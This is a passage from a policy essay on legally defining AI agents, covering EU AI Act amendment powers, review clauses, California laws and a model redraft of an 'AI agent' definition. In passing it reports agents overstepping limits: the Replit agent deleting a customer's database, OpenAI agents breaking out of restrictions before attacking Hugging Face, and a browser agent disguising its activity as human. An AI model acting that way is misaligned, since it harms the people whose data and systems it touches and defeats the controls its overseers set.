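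The main objection is fair notice, because a company that has followed every word of a definition may still learn years later that it broke the law. This objection is serious for criminal penalties but weaker for an order to comply from now on. Canada's 2024 reform added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for a company that described its design in advance.

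The EU's July regulation contains a narrower safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a "safety component" of a product unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A lift program that predicts which floors will be busy is therefore exempt, but not if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

The regulation gives providers two other ways to avoid obligations. When someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the new provider documents and technical access. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should make that change, which gives it another reason to write a disclaimer. For uses on the high-risk list, the regulation also moves the cut-off date for exempting existing systems to December 2027, so providers have a reason to launch before then.

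### Powers to amend a definition

The AI Act lets the Commission change parts of the law through delegated acts, without a full new vote by Parliament and the member states. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Autonomy is more useful as one of several criteria than as a threshold, because a company can't then escape the rules by changing one setting.

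The first condition severely limits which agents the Commission can add. It could probably add an agent that manages hospital admissions, since essential services are one of the listed areas. It couldn't add agents that pay ordinary invoices or maintain company databases, because no area covers them. The Commission has much more freedom to amend the list of codes that mentions agentic AI, but that list matters far less.

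Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no deadline and does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Recital 111 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjustment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models then need less compute, while more efficient hardware might be a reason to raise it, because more developers will cross it.

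Delegation also gives officials power over who has legal duties. The EU limits this power by letting either Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, revoke it at any time or block a delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the period. In the United States, the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, but accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to give a term its meaning. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding from the decision that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. A bill could, for example, let the FTC change a spending limit by rule, within a range that Congress sets.

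Delegated acts aren't necessarily much faster than legislation. The July regulation took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. After the Commission has consulted on and drafted a delegated act, the objection period alone can last six months. A statute could lower its compute limit by a fixed fraction each year unless the regulator intervened. Developers just below the limit would then no longer benefit from delay, though the falling limit might cover harmless models if progress slowed.

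### Scheduled reviews

A review clause makes officials revisit a definition even when nobody is lobbying them to change it. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the high-risk list and the list of banned practices once a year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas.

The first annual assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the AI Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted member states at meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of banned practices, and member states generally thought it premature to change the high-risk list. They had little evidence because the high-risk rules weren't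 yet in force. The yearly reviews will have the same problem until at least December 2027.

In July 2026 the EU nevertheless banned two more practices, including the non-consensual sexual images, citing the spread of "nudification" apps. The member states had answered about a year earlier, so their answers weren't necessarily wrong at the time. But the episode suggests that a visible harm can prompt a change in the law faster than an annual questionnaire can.

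SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Cavello and colleagues suggest that these reviews helped soften criticism of the compute threshold. An obvious subject for the first review is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models fall below 10²⁶ operations. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to make them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

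### Redrafting a weak definition

The following clause resembles many current proposals:

"AI agent" means an AI system designed to complete multi-step tasks autonomously, without human approval.

Four changes close its most obvious loopholes, and each brings in something harmless.

| Change | Evasion it closes | Harmless system it newly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "autonomously, without human approval" with "whether or not a person approves its actions" | Shipping with approvals on, or hiring a clerk to click "accept" | A chatbot that compares hotels while the user directs each search |
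| Replace "complete multi-step tasks" with "send money, change stored records, run code or act in a similar way" | Dividing a task among sub-agents that each do one step | An assistant that adds a dentist's appointment to a calendar |
| Replace "designed to" with "that can, with tools it comes with or that its settings let a user connect" | Writing a disclaimer, or selling the agent without its payment tool | A chatbot whose owner never opens the menu of tools |
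| Add "directly or through other software that it starts or directs" | Using an orchestrator that only gives orders, or an agent that launches a fixed script to make the payment | An assistant that starts the nightly backup |

The second change also excludes the hotel chatbot from the definition, because it only reads pages. In the fourth change, "starts or directs" is safer than "writes". A chatbot without tools can write a payment script for a shopkeeper to copy and run, so "writes" would make nearly every chatbot an agent.

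The result is broad, so a second layer should carry the heavier duties:

"Covered agent" means an AI agent whose access lets it (a) pay out more than €1,000 a day in total across all its accounts, or (b) change or delete live records about more than 1,000 people.

This clause excludes the calendar assistant and the chatbot with the unopened menu, but covers the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives. It says "with access" rather than "that someone has given access" so that it still applies when an agent breaks out of its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. It also covers harmless systems, such as a sports club's agent that updates the addresses of 1,400 members.

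A company could still claim that its coding agent has no access to the bank account, even though the agent can read a file containing the password. It would help if the law presumed that an agent that can run code has covered access unless its deployer shows that the agent's permissions rule this out. This presumption should apply only to businesses, because otherwise students who use such agents would have to prove that their laptops contain nothing valuable.

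A firm could also stay under a payment limit by having two agents pay out €999 each. A final clause could count separate agents or accounts as one if a main purpose of separating them was to stay under a limit. A firm could still give each branch its own agent for security reasons, but it would be wise to record why.

The finished definition treats the coding agent the same whether approvals are on or off. It excludes the script that reorders stock if "AI system" has its EU meaning, which requires inference. The text is much longer than the original and harder to read, but many small businesses could apply the second layer by checking the agent's daily payment limit and the number of people in their database.

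### The case for not defining agents

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They argue that even careful definitions will soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. US vehicle safety standards, for example, were written on the assumption that only humans drive. They first recommend regulating behaviour instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where a law must distinguish robots from people or other machines, they would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

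A recent US bill supports their criticism of nouns. According to Policy Gradients' *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the GUARD Act of 2026 describes the robots it targets as moving on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". The maker of a four-legged robot could escape this definition by adding another pair of legs. By contrast, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) discusses, bans getting around a ticket site's controls and doesn't define a ticket-buying bot. Redesigning the software therefore doesn't help a scalper who still bypasses the purchase limit.

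California took a similar approach to liability in AB 316, which passed the Assembly 78–0 on its final vote (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Baker Botts). Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section defines artificial intelligence in words close to the EU's, but companies have almost no reason to evade that definition. A firm that proved its software was an ordinary script would only regain the right to argue that the script caused the harm autonomously, which no court is likely to accept.

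AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Baker McKenzie points out that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. If an agent built from three companies' products empties a bank account, each company can argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the others would connect. The law also applies only after harm has occurred and someone has sued.

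Baker McKenzie describes another case that didn't depend on a definition of an agent. A large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that allegedly used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court found that the marketplace would probably succeed under computer-access laws and ordered the developer to stop the agent. The order is on hold during an appeal, so it is still unclear whether a user's permission is enough to make an agent's access lawful.

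Laws about conduct can go out of date too. Cavello and colleagues recommend considering technology-neutral laws, but they note that early internet copyright law was written on the assumption that a central company could take material down, so it suited large platforms much better than peer-to-peer networks. The difference between regulating conduct and regulating types of system is also smaller than it sounds, since "an AI system that can send money" defines a type of system by what it can do. When the US derivatives regulator replaced Regulation AT with broad principles, exchanges still had to decide which traders and software needed controls.

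### Duties that need something to count

Some duties can't work unless the law defines the software they cover, not just the conduct it regulates. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have organisations find every agent on their systems, and Senator Warner's draft would require providers to register certain agents with the FTC. A contractor needs to know which software to list, and a website can't check an agent's identification unless the law specifies which software must carry it.

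A definition of an agent may not be enough, because the law must also specify what counts as one agent. Suppose a company gives the same coding agent to 150 programmers, and each copy runs four sub-agents. An inventory could list one product, 150 copies, or 750 running programs, counting each copy and its four sub-agents. Listing one product wouldn't help anyone shut down a faulty copy, and the number of running programs may change every few minutes.

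*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people deploy agents in real settings. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*, even though a register entry for the product would have been identical in both places.

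Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act's drafters deliberately left "agent" undefined. They advise providers to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which would make inventories more useful. An inventory law could similarly count logins, meaning each password or digital key that lets software change a live system. If each programmer's sub-agents share one login, the company would have 150 entries, each with a named person who can cancel it. The stock script would also need an entry if it logs in to place orders. That is a small burden for a shop with one script, but a large company might have thousands, so a legislature might limit the duty to logins that can move money or delete records.
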